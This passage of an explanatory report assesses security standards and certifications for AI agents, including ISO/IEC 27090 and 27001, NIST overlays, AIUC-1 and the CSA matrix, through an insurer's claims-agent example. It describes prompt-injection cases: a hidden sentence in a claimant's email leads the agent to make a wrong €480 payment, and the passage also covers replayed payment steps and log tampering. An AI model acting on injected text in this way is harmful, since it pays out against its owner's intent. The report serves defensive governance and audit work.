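IsecT's account of the published standard mentions no threat that is specific to agents. It does list prompt injection, which is the main way to make an agent act against its owner, so the standard's advice on it should be useful to the insurer. It is unclear whether the standard also covers what can follow an injection, such as an agent storing a false note, passing a job to another agent or combining two permissions that are harmless on their own.

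In *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090*, Cowper (2026) examined the standard's final draft in May and concluded that sequences of actions by agents fall outside its scope. According to Cowper, the draft treats prompt injection as a problem with a single request. It recommends logging but doesn't specify the format, the timing or how to protect the log from tampering. Committees normally make only editorial changes after a final draft, so these gaps probably remain in the published version.

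Cowper identifies four gaps:

1. An attacker could resubmit a valid earlier step, such as an order to pay €480, to make the agent's system act on it again.
2. The standard doesn't ask for a signed record of each decision before the action takes place, so nobody can tell later whether a safeguard refused an action or never ran.
3. It doesn't ask for such records to be linked, so someone could alter one step in a sequence without leaving a trace in the others.
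4. It has no way to close a finished sequence permanently, so an attacker with stolen credentials could add a step afterwards.

Cowper's company sells a product with a remedy for each of the four gaps, which is a reason to doubt that they are the ones that matter most. Resubmitted payment orders are also a familiar problem in ordinary payment systems. In the case of the flooded basement, the product's checks could all have passed, because the agent took every step once and in the right order. Signed and linked records would have helped an investigator, but the customer would still have received the €480.

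Cowper's finding about scope still seems sound, and it matters more than the list of four. ISO/IEC 42001 does little to make up for the omission. Dhiman describes a widening gap between that standard and AI agents. The insurer can apply the standard's requirements on monitoring and repeated risk assessment to agents, as Help Net Security suggests, but has to work out for itself what to look for.

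### Cloud services have their own controls

ISO and IEC treated cloud computing differently. ISO/IEC 27017 adds four controls for cloud services to the 93 in ISO/IEC 27002, and IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27017* lists them from the second edition, which came out in August 2026:

- shared roles and responsibilities in cloud computing (5.38);
- an agreement on the roles and responsibilities of the cloud service partner (5.39);
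- segregation in virtual computing environments, which keeps customers on the same machines apart (8.35);
- detecting and preventing unauthorised use of cloud services (8.36).

The numbering continues from the last controls in ISO/IEC 27002, 5.37 and 8.34, so a company can add the four controls to its existing list. The standard also gives advice for cloud customers and cloud providers side by side.

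AI security has no such set of controls. ISO/IEC 42001 has numbered controls, but they are mostly about governance, and ISO/IEC 27090 arranges its advice by threat. An AI equivalent of the cloud standard could include a control 8.37 requiring an independent check before text from an untrusted source can trigger a payment or any other privileged action. The insurer could then ask a supplier whether it had implemented 8.37, which is much harder to answer vaguely than whether it follows the guidance on prompt injection.

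The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the cloud controls aren't in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 either, so a company doesn't have to justify leaving them out of its statement of applicability. Prompt injection is also harder to write a control for because it has no dependable solution, but that would be a poor reason to leave out a control that limits the damage.

### Four years for one standard

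Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) lists a 46-page public draft from April 2025. The ballot on it closed that July, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, and ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* dates the final draft stage to 12 March 2026. Publication took another seven months, during which Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

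Four years is not unusual, as the second edition of the cloud standard also took from 2022 to 2026. The first edition appeared in 2015, nine years after Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. By that comparison, ISO and IEC have been quick with AI.

The general standards will take longer. SC 27 has begun to revise ISO/IEC 27002, and changes to its controls would affect Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. At the end of May 2026, the committee asked its members whether the current controls have gaps and whether to add new ones. According to IsecT's *Generic infosec controls*, AI governance and security was among the most popular suggestions, along with quantum-resistant cryptography. Only about 4% of some 800 experts (roughly 32 people) replied, so this is weak evidence of what the whole committee wants.

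Hinson expected a second round of questions after a meeting in September 2026, a discussion of the answers in March 2027, and then several years of drafting. On that timetable, Annex A is unlikely to have a control for AI much before 2030. Hinson also thinks any new control would be hard to justify, because ISO/IEC 27002 doesn't describe the risks its controls are supposed to reduce, not even ransomware.

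The revision of ISO 31000 is further along. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/CD 31000*. A draft for wider ballot normally comes next. ISO/IEC 23894 relies on the 2018 edition, so it will probably need an update after the revision is finished.

### Is the slow process worth it?

Companies that don't wait for ISO have plenty of other guidance, but it isn't always consistent. In April 2026, several organisations that publish AI security guidance formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their work. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Lee said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. One of the group's first tasks was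 to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean.

The press release also attributes real incidents to this fragmentation, but the survey figures it cites are about a lack of skills, not too many frameworks. In the survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps.

A single international standard is still useful for terms and methods that change slowly. Data poisoning and model theft, for example, were threats in 2022 and still are, and a shared standard lets a supplier in one country and a customer in another use the same names for them. Hinson accepts that such a fluid field is extremely difficult to standardise. ISO keeps improving its standards after publication, and Hinson thinks the best of them stabilise markets.

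Waiting for ISO's guidance mainly hurts companies that use new kinds of systems, such as agents. Other groups had already published guidance. The European standards body ETSI released security requirements for AI nine months before ISO/IEC 27090 came out, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). OWASP, a software security group, constantly updates its *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page guide.

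Slow formal standards can also draw on faster open guides. Contributors to a guide can try out new material in public, and a standards committee can later adopt the parts that have held up. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy, donated its map of AI threats to the AI Exchange, and the committee for ISO/IEC 27090 then accepted it into the standard. The consultancy says contributions from the Exchange helped the committee finish sooner.

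Hinson has suggested something similar for ISO/IEC 27002, which could become a short overview that refers readers to specialist standards on subjects such as cloud and AI security. Specialists could then update their own part without reopening the rest. This would give ISO/IEC 27090 a much clearer place next to ISO/IEC 27001. It might not speed up the process much, though, since ISO/IEC 27090 is already a specialist standard and still took four years.

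## What do supplements from outside ISO add?

Supplements from outside ISO add requirements written for agents and numbered security controls for AI, which a company can copy into its statement of applicability. ISO's own AI standards have neither. But the US government's most detailed work on agents is unfinished, and AIUC-1, a certifiable standard for agents, leaves general security to standards such as ISO/IEC 27001.

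Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 allows the insurer to add controls from these documents to its ISMS, but the standard doesn't require it to use any of them.

### What is a control overlay?

NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. Its makers select the relevant controls, change the wording where necessary, suggest values for the blanks and add advice.

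For example, in a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) suggests scanning for vulnerabilities (RA-05) when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. For impact analysis (CM-04), which means working out what a change will do before making it, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. A risk manager who had read this would find it harder to dismiss a small change as insignificant under clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001.

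NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's home page, lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The insurer would have needed the generative overlay while its model drafted letters, and would now need the single-agent one. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* also describes a multi-agent overlay for agents that coordinate their actions, which would suit the insurer if its claims agent started passing work to a payment agent. Companies can combine overlays and adopt as many or as few of NIST's suggestions as they like.

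On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project, changing "AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems" and the abbreviation to COSIS. It did so because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Older documents keep their titles, so an insurer that cites this work should use the document numbers.

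### No overlay for agents yet

NIST plans five volumes: an overview (NISTIR 8605), then predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). It aimed to publish a first draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it set a new target of the quarter ending in June for the overview and the predictive AI volume. The project page, as updated on 20 October, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. No volume had appeared, even as a draft, and the one on agents is planned last. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

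The insurer can already take ideas from the outline, but it should be careful about applying advice on predictive AI to a language model. For control SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This may work for sensor readings from a factory, but for a customer's email it comes close to the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the NCSC calls dangerous. The problem could arise even in one of the outline's own two examples, a system that reads job applicants' résumés, if that system used a language model.

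In the overlays, NIST also assumes that the user has already implemented its "moderate" baseline, a standard selection of controls from SP 800-53, and may list an extension to a control without the control itself. A company that chose its controls under ISO/IEC 27001 instead would have to check whether it has the omitted control. NIST asked reviewers whether it should make a different assumption, so this may change.

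The catalogue behind the overlays contains a control on provenance (SR-04), which Annex A lacks. NIST proposes to include this control in the predictive overlay, and it would suit the insurer's 200,000 training letters.

### Priorities for a security team

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) consider each outcome from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They propose a priority for each outcome under each angle, from 1 (highest) to 3.

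Megas and colleagues give managing identities and credentials priority 1 for securing AI systems. They want each system to have a unique, traceable identity, so that an organisation can connect actions to the system that took them. They are blunter than the overlay outline about changes, warning that even small ones may introduce risks that are "unknowable ahead of time" and that it can be impossible to predict the effect without making the change and testing the result. Their advice on incidents includes reducing a model's access and restoring earlier versions of the model, and possibly of its training data.

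Many of the profile's entries state only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This supports the view that much of Annex A carries over to AI, at least for security. The profile covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address false deadlines or biased refusals that have no security cause.

The profile is a preliminary draft. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The insurer could use the draft to set priorities, but would need another source for the wording of a control.

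### Who is the agent acting for?

NIST's project on agent identity comes closest to addressing the problem in the flooded basement case, where the agent had permission to pay but took its orders from the wrong person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents inside a company.

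Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, and how an agent should prove that it is acting on someone's behalf. They ask whether a user is allowed to see an answer in which the agent has combined data from several sources. They also ask what would prevent prompt injection, and what would limit the damage afterwards.

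They propose tracking the source of prompts and other inputs and using it to decide what an agent may do. Unlike ordinary identity checks, this would give the payment system in the basement case a record that "burst pipe" came from the claimant's own email.

Work on delegation is more advanced. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about the project, describes technical standards that build on OAuth, a common method for giving one program limited access to another. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, allows permissions much narrower than "may make payments". Transaction Tokens, another specification, is meant to carry the original authority along a chain of people and agents and help narrow it at each step. This could stop an employee who is allowed to settle only household claims from using a chain of three agents to get car claims paid.

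NIST also warns against sharing passwords, leaving keys valid for months and granting broad access, which are habits companies developed long before agents. It is wary of frequent requests for human approval because they can cause approval fatigue.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the demonstration as a potential project. The initial scope leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the work will at first give the insurer little help with claims filed by customers' own agents.

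On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which adds an index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The January outline links each overlay control to attacks in the catalogue's 2025 edition, so NIST will probably have to revisit those links before it reaches the agent volume.

### 247 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance

Companies that want a ready-made list of controls can use the AI Controls Matrix, a free spreadsheet from the Cloud Security Alliance. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the July edition, which has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas. One area, model security, has 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning, prompt injection and protecting the weights.

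The Cloud Security Alliance also supplies guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists separate versions for five roles, including companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. The insurer was an AI customer while it rented a model. If it retrains a ready-made model, it takes on some of a model provider's work and should read the guidelines for both roles.

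The Alliance compared its controls with other frameworks:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |

In each comparison, the Alliance checked whether the other framework covers each of its 247 controls. A company that meets ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore estimate how much more it would have to do to meet the matrix. The figures don't show how much of ISO/IEC 42001 the matrix covers.

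The direction of the comparison matters. If one list has four controls, another has ten, and three appear on both, the longer list covers 75% of the shorter one, but the shorter list covers only 30% of the longer one. Bregkou recommends the matrix to companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That may be good advice because the matrix is more specific, but the 59% figure isn't evidence for it.

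The result for ISO/IEC 42001, that only five of the 247 controls have no counterpart, also looks generous. Security isn't one of the nine subjects of that standard's controls, while the matrix covers data centres and the management of encryption keys. The Alliance probably accepted broad management requirements as at least partial cover for specific security measures. The insurer should check the rows that matter to its agent before relying on the total.

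### AIUC-1 and the standards it leans on

AIUC-1 is made for AI agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists the six areas it covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Reliability includes behaving predictably and handling errors, so the insurer's false 60-day deadline fits much more clearly under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 27001.

AIUC-1 had 51 requirements in March 2026, and its first accredited auditor was Schellman, a large audit firm, according to a blog post by the software vendor Aguardic, *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026). The post credits a consortium of more than 100 security chiefs and contributors from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic, but arc42 points out that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of a single small company. That company can update the standard several times a year, which helps with a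 fast-changing subject like agents, but customers then need to ask which edition a supplier met.

AIUC-1 has no counterpart for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls. Bregkou attributes 97 of these gaps to a deliberate choice to leave general security, such as physical protection, staff matters and business continuity, to ISO/IEC 27001 or to SOC 2, an audit report on a service company's controls. Of the other 150 controls, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 (47%), partly covers 73 (49%) and misses seven (5%). The seven include a control against prompt injection. This omission is surprising for an agent standard, though a company could still partly meet the control through AIUC-1's other security requirements.

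AIUC-1 leaves general security to another standard, which is reasonable because it avoids duplicate rules, but an insurer that holds only an AIUC-1 certificate may have poor backups. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the choice of AI controls to the company, so an insurer certified only to that standard may never have considered hidden instructions in emails.

An insurer that holds both certificates can still have a gap if they cover different things. Suppose the AIUC-1 assessment covers the claims agent, and the ISMS covers the claims department and its own servers, but the agent's notes are stored on a contractor's server outside the ISMS. The AIUC-1 assessor leaves that server's access rights and backups to ISO/IEC 27001, and the ISO/IEC 27001 auditor doesn't inspect the server because it is out of scope. Neither makes a mistake, but nobody checks whether an outsider can edit the notes. The insurer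 can prevent this by extending the ISMS to everything the agent depends on and recording which audit covers each control.

### Government guidance and European standards

Six national cyber agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. They advise organisations to limit each agent's privileges, give it its own identity, isolate it from systems it doesn't need and log its actions. Annex A already has controls on privileged access (A.8.2), identity (A.5.16), network separation (A.8.22) and logging (A.8.15). The guidance mainly helps by applying these controls to agents, which makes it harder for an insurer to treat its claims agent as just another program. Following it doesn't earn a certificate, and the insurer has to turn the advice into controls itself.

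Enough isolation would limit the damage in the basement case. The insurer could have one agent read emails without access to the payment system and pass on only a claim number and an amount. A false claim could still get through, but a hidden instruction couldn't make that agent use the payment system for anything else.

Europe has a finished standard on AI security, ETSI's EN 304 223 from January 2026. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it divides the work among developers, operators and those responsible for data. It requires developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Operators such as the insurer could write that duty into a contract with their model provider. The standard applies to AI systems in general and has no separate controls for agents.

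CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are responsible for the standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act, and EN 304 223 isn't one of them. The subjects of these standards include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the drafts define risk as the Act does, as harm to people. They were originally due in April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public enquiry until that October. A finished standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

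The main high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the standards bodies more time, but the insurer's agent may not count as high-risk.

### Scoring autonomy and context

Some researchers have tried to improve how risks are rated. *AURA* (2025) proposes a framework for AI agents. The framework combines scores for different aspects of risk into a single number, called gamma, and lets people step in when a risk needs their judgement. *CORTEX* (2025) starts from likelihood and impact and adjusts the result for the setting, legal and governance factors, and technical weaknesses such as drift. It then uses simulation to show how uncertain the rating is.

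In a simplified example, the insurer rates wrong answers at 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which gives a score of 6, below its limit of 8. It then multiplies the score by a factor for autonomy, which is 1 if an employee checks every draft and 2 if the agent pays without approval. The score for the paying agent rises to 12, so the insurer has to act even though the model is the same.

However, the conclusion depends on the factor. If the insurer had chosen 1.3 instead of 2, the score would be 7.8 and the insurer could leave the agent unchanged. Relying on these scores would require evidence that agents with high scores cause more harm, but there appears to be no published test of either framework against the later failures of agents in use. CORTEX groups weaknesses using more than 1,200 reported AI incidents. These reports are a good basis for deciding what to look for, but they don't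 show how many similar systems ran without trouble, so they aren't enough to determine how much weight each factor should have.

For now, the insurer could use such a score to decide which agents to examine first, but a low score shouldn't be a reason to skip testing.

### Three additions to the insurer's list

The supplements differ a good deal in what the insurer can use today.

| Supplement | State of the work | Specific to agents? | What it offers an ISMS |
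|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Partial outline | Planned for the last volume | Numbered controls with suggested settings |
| NIST profile | Preliminary draft | In places | Priorities |
| NIST identity project | Concept paper | Yes | Technical standards to consider |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Finished | Not mainly | Numbered controls and audit guidelines |
| AIUC-1 | In use, often updated | Yes | Requirements and a separate certificate |
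| ETSI EN 304 223 | Finished | No | Requirements for each role |
| Six-agency guidance | Finished | Yes | Advice to turn into controls |

Suppose the insurer's risk assessment finds three risks above its limit: agents that exceed an employee's authority, payments triggered by hidden instructions, and untested changes. The insurer takes a control for each from the supplements, adapts the wording to its claims work, and adds the controls to its statement of applicability.

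| Control and source | Reason for including it | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has its own identity, and each request carries the limits of the employee who started it (NIST's profile and identity project) | A chain of agents could pay car claims for an employee who may settle only household claims | Identities yes, limits by March |
| A claimant's text alone can't release a payment (AI Controls Matrix, AIS-15, on prompt injection) | A hidden sentence could turn a flood into a burst pipe | Yes |
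| Staff analyse and test every new model version or tool, and every 500 new stored notes (NIST's SP 800-53, CM-04) | Small changes can alter how the agent decides | Yes |

An auditor could check the identity control by picking 60 of the agent's roughly 2,000 daily payments at random and tracing each from the payment log to an agent, and from the agent to an employee or a standing rule. If one payment in 20 had no such trail, the chance that the sample would miss the problem is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Once the limits are in place, the auditor can also watch an employee with household authority submit a test car claim through the chain and check that the payment system refuses it.

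For the control on claimants' text, the insurer decides that its payment software will release money automatically only if a plumber from its own network has directly confirmed the cause of the damage. An employee reviews all other claims with the original email. If 400 of the 2,000 daily payments lack a confirmation and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take about 13 hours a day, enough work for two people. The evidence would be the software's settings, a list of who can change them, and a test claim with a hidden instruction and no plumber's report.

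An auditor learns much more from one such test than from one test of the model, because the payment rule is ordinary software and gives the same result each time, whatever the agent has written in the file. The auditor mainly has to check that no payment can bypass the rule.

For the control on changes, the auditor can compare the insurer's records with outside facts. If the insurer's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable and moved to each release, the records should include an analysis for each of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, dated before that version started paying claims. Each analysis should list the test emails, the number of runs and the failures. The auditor can also check the number of notes stored in the agent's memory, since 1,700 notes should have led to three further reviews.

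The insurer could have claimed, perhaps correctly, that Annex A already covers all of this under identity management (A.5.16), secure architecture (A.8.27) and change management (A.8.32). But an auditor who reads "A.8.32, implemented" has no particular reason to ask about an agent's stored notes. If the document specifies a review "every 500 new stored notes", the auditor can ask to see the last one.

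## What does an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate show about a company's AI?

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working information security management system within a scope the company chose. The company's AI may be outside that scope. Even if the AI is in scope, a company with no control against prompt injection can still hold a valid certificate.

Suppose the insurer wants to replace its claims agent with one from an outside supplier, and the supplier's salesperson sends a certificate.

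### How the supplier got its certificate

The supplier first decided whether the certificate would cover the whole company or only part of it. IBM's *What is ISO 27001?* explains that managers may limit the scope to a single business unit or location, in which case the certificate applies only there. The supplier then hired a certification body, which should be accredited by a national accreditation body.

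Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen's *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* describes the audit's two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the statement of applicability. In the second, the auditor checks whether the company follows them. A company that passes gets a certificate, typically valid for three years, with surveillance audits during that time and a recertification audit at the end. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026) describes the surveillance audits as annual. Getting certified usually takes six to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000.

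Auditors can't inspect everything, so they take samples. Suppose the supplier has 30 systems in scope and the auditor looks closely at six on each visit. If the auditor picked them at random, the agent would have a 20% chance of being sampled on each visit and about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of being sampled at least once in the first three audits. A good auditor chooses by risk and would probably pick the agent because it can pay out money. But an auditor who knows little about agents may mistake it for an ordinary claims application.

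An agent's model may also change several times between yearly audit visits, so the auditor would mostly check whether the supplier's own procedure had caught each change.

### Reading the certificate

ProcessUnity makes software for managing risks from suppliers. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (ProcessUnity, 2023) is short. It covers the development, support and maintenance of the company's "third-party risks and cybersecurity workflow platforms" at a single site in Massachusetts, and refers to version 1 of the statement of applicability, dated 20 July 2023.

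From this, a customer can infer that an AI assistant added to those platforms in 2025 would probably be in scope, but one that a sister company built and ran elsewhere would not. A statement of applicability from July 2023 can't list a control designed for an assistant that didn't exist yet, so the customer should ask for the current version.

The printed expiry date needs checking too. The certificate is for the 2013 edition of the standard and is dated to expire on 15 September 2026, but according to IBM, certified organisations had to move to the 2022 edition by 31 October 2025. A customer shown this certificate in early 2026 should have asked for its replacement.

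The insurer's supplier could be in any of three positions, all with the same certificate on its website.

| The supplier's agent | Can the certificate be valid? | What the insurer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary outside the scope runs it | Yes | Nothing about the agent |
| It is in scope, but the supplier never considered prompt injection | Yes, unless the auditor objects to the risk assessment | The agent's accounts, backups and logs come under an audited system |
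| It is in scope, and the supplier has listed a rule that a claimant's text can't release a payment | Yes | An auditor could have tested the rule, though perhaps didn't |

The second position is the easiest to misread. The certificate is for the management system, and as ENISA noted, organisation-level compliance doesn't replace an analysis of each system. But the supplier can truthfully say that its agent is "covered by our ISO 27001 certification", and the insurer may take this to mean that someone tested the agent by attacking it.

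### What the insurer can see, and what it should ask

IBM publishes its certificates but treats its statements of applicability as confidential and supplies them on request. SolarWinds' *Trust Center* gives its certificate's scope and locations and offers compliance reports on request. SolarWinds withholds detailed findings from its security tests because they could help attackers. That is reasonable, but customers who don't request documents see little beyond the certificate's scope.

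The statement of applicability is more useful, but it doesn't show how well the listed controls work. The insurer should therefore ask about the agent directly:

1. Does the scope include this agent, the servers that store its notes, and the team that maintains it?
2. Who provides the underlying model, and which of that provider's services does its own certificate cover?
3. Which controls in the current statement of applicability deal with prompt injection, wrong payments and model updates? If there are none, did the risk assessment consider these risks?
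4. Did the auditor examine the agent at the last visit, and did anyone on the audit team know how language models work?
5. When did you last test the agent, on which model version, with how many runs and how many failures? Did the attackers get repeated attempts?
6. What counts as a significant change to the agent, and what was the last one?

A supplier may have good reasons not to share its full risk assessment, but it has less reason to withhold the number of test runs. If the salesperson answers the fifth question by sending the certificate again, that suggests the supplier can't or won't answer it.

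### The certificates of AI companies

AI companies often certify named services. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system in January 2025 and also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, as the company described it in 2025, covered the business editions of ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. That scope wouldn't cover a medical report that an insurer's employee pasted into a personal ChatGPT account.

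IBM tells customers to check the contract documents for each service to see whether it is certified. Coverage can depend on where a service runs, too. Salesforce says its current certificate also includes services running on Google Cloud.

None of these certificates covers a product that a customer builds. If the insurer's supplier builds its agent on a model from Anthropic, Anthropic's auditors haven't looked at the supplier's instructions to the model, the agent's stored notes or its connection to the payment system. Most of what went wrong in the flooded basement case happened in those parts.

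### Who audits the AI auditors?

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The certification body must make sure its audit teams understand AI and its risks. It must also allow enough time for the audit, given how complex the company's AI systems are and whether the company develops or only uses them.

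This partly answers the insurer's fourth question, but only if the supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because an auditor who checks the supplier against ISO/IEC 27001 alone doesn't have to meet ISO/IEC 42006. Even under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit is not a product test. A competent auditor can ask why the supplier ran only five test emails, but doesn't have to run 300 more.

### SolarWinds and Equifax

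Critics of certification often cite SolarWinds, an American software company. Attackers put a backdoor in updates to Orion, its network monitoring product, and about 18,000 customers installed them between March and June 2020. The attackers had inserted the backdoor while the company's systems were building the finished program, so the source code looked clean and the updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. They then broke into roughly 100 organisations, including the US Treasury.

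Darapaneni and colleagues write that SolarWinds held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations at the time, but they say this in a discussion question for students and give no source. The other available records don't confirm it. In an undated forum thread, *is solarwinds iso 27001 compliant*, someone answers by pointing to a certificate for MAX Backup, a different product from Orion. Orion had a certificate, *Certificate CCN-CC-001/2019* (2019), but the Centro Criptológico Nacional, a Spanish government agency, issued it under Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating individual products. It applied to version 3.0 of the edition for the US government. SolarWinds now has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the development of its products at eight locations, but this doesn't show whether it had one in 2020.

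If SolarWinds' 2020 certificate covered only a backup product, the attack on Orion is no evidence against ISO/IEC 27001. If it covered Orion, a certified company failed to notice intruders in its build system for months. A customer who knew only that "SolarWinds is ISO 27001 certified" couldn't tell whether the certificate covered Orion. The same uncertainty about scope applies to Binance.

Equifax, a credit reporting company, is a better documented example. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev report in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* that Equifax was certified when attackers stole the personal data of more than 147 million people in 2017. The standard already required it to deal with known vulnerabilities (the control is now A.8.8), but its staff had failed to patch one, so adding controls to Annex A wouldn't have helped. Some of its subsidiaries had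 relied on the certificate instead of carrying out proper security reviews of their own.

Danylak and colleagues also tested what makes employees follow such rules. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud provider where a colleague shares a password to save time and money. People who perceived a greater security threat felt more fear, and fear made them more willing to comply. A perceived threat of losing customers had the opposite effect. The experiment was online and measured intentions, so people may act differently at work. Still, it suggests that companies that get certified mainly because customers demand it may weaken compliance if they give their staff the same reason.

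### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Surprisingly little research can show whether security frameworks improve results in practice, and two famous breaches are not enough to settle the question. McIntosh and colleagues cite several studies that found only limited evidence of improvement.

Many studies of certificates measure their financial effects. Özmen and colleagues review two small studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no stock market benefit, and a larger one, of 111 announcements, that found a positive reaction. But *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found that certified companies' shares did worse than expected. Investors may be reacting to the cost of certification or to the hope of new contracts, so these results are weak evidence about breaches.

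A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators is more relevant because it examined the effect of certification on their technical security. According to NTNU, the university behind the study, the effect was significant and positive for small operators, inconclusive for medium-sized operators and negative for large operators. Small operators may have had more room to improve, but that wouldn't explain the negative effect for large ones.

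The best evidence is about security measures, whether or not a company has a certificate for them. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. Companies with more precautions reported more incidents, probably because companies buy security after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it.

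To get around this, the researchers split the 993 companies that knew about a 2017 government cybersecurity directive into those that had fully implemented it and those that had not.

| | Fully implemented | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an incident in the past year | 42% | 49% |

An extra 1.1 precautions was associated with an incident rate seven percentage points lower, or about six points per precaution. The researchers' full model also accounts for size, industry and online presence. For large companies that use cloud services, it estimates an 81% chance of an incident with 13 precautions and 58% with 18, a drop of nearly five points per precaution.

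These figures are right only if the directive reduced incidents solely through the 20 precautions in the survey, which is doubtful. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of a vigilant company, and a vigilant company probably does many useful things that aren't on the list. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that staff had to deal with.

Research on certificates has the same difficulty. Careful companies are probably more likely to get certified, which makes certificates look more effective than they are. But companies with valuable data and demanding customers are also more likely to get certified, and attackers prefer to target them, which makes certificates look less effective.

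Surveys also miss breaches that companies don't detect. Suppose 10% of certified companies and 15% of the others suffer a breach each year, but the certified ones detect 80% of their breaches and the others only 40%. A survey would record breaches at 8% of certified companies and 6% of the others, so the certified companies would look less secure even though fewer of them were breached. The UK government warns of this problem in its own survey, since organisations can only report the incidents they have detected.

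Following the same companies before and after certification would help. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* has tracked medium and large businesses and high-income charities since 2021, and it might be usable for this. However, 44% of those willing to continue after the third wave didn't take part in the fourth. Even if companies had fewer ordinary breaches after certification, the insurer wouldn't know whether their AI agents were safer.

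### The case for asking for one anyway

An insurer should test the agent but also consider the supplier's certificate, because a test covers only one version on one day. The controls that agents need mostly depend on somebody doing routine work for years after the test. For example, a review after every 500 stored notes requires someone to count the notes, someone to carry out the review and a record that it took place. A certified supplier already has to assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds, and an outside auditor checks that it does.

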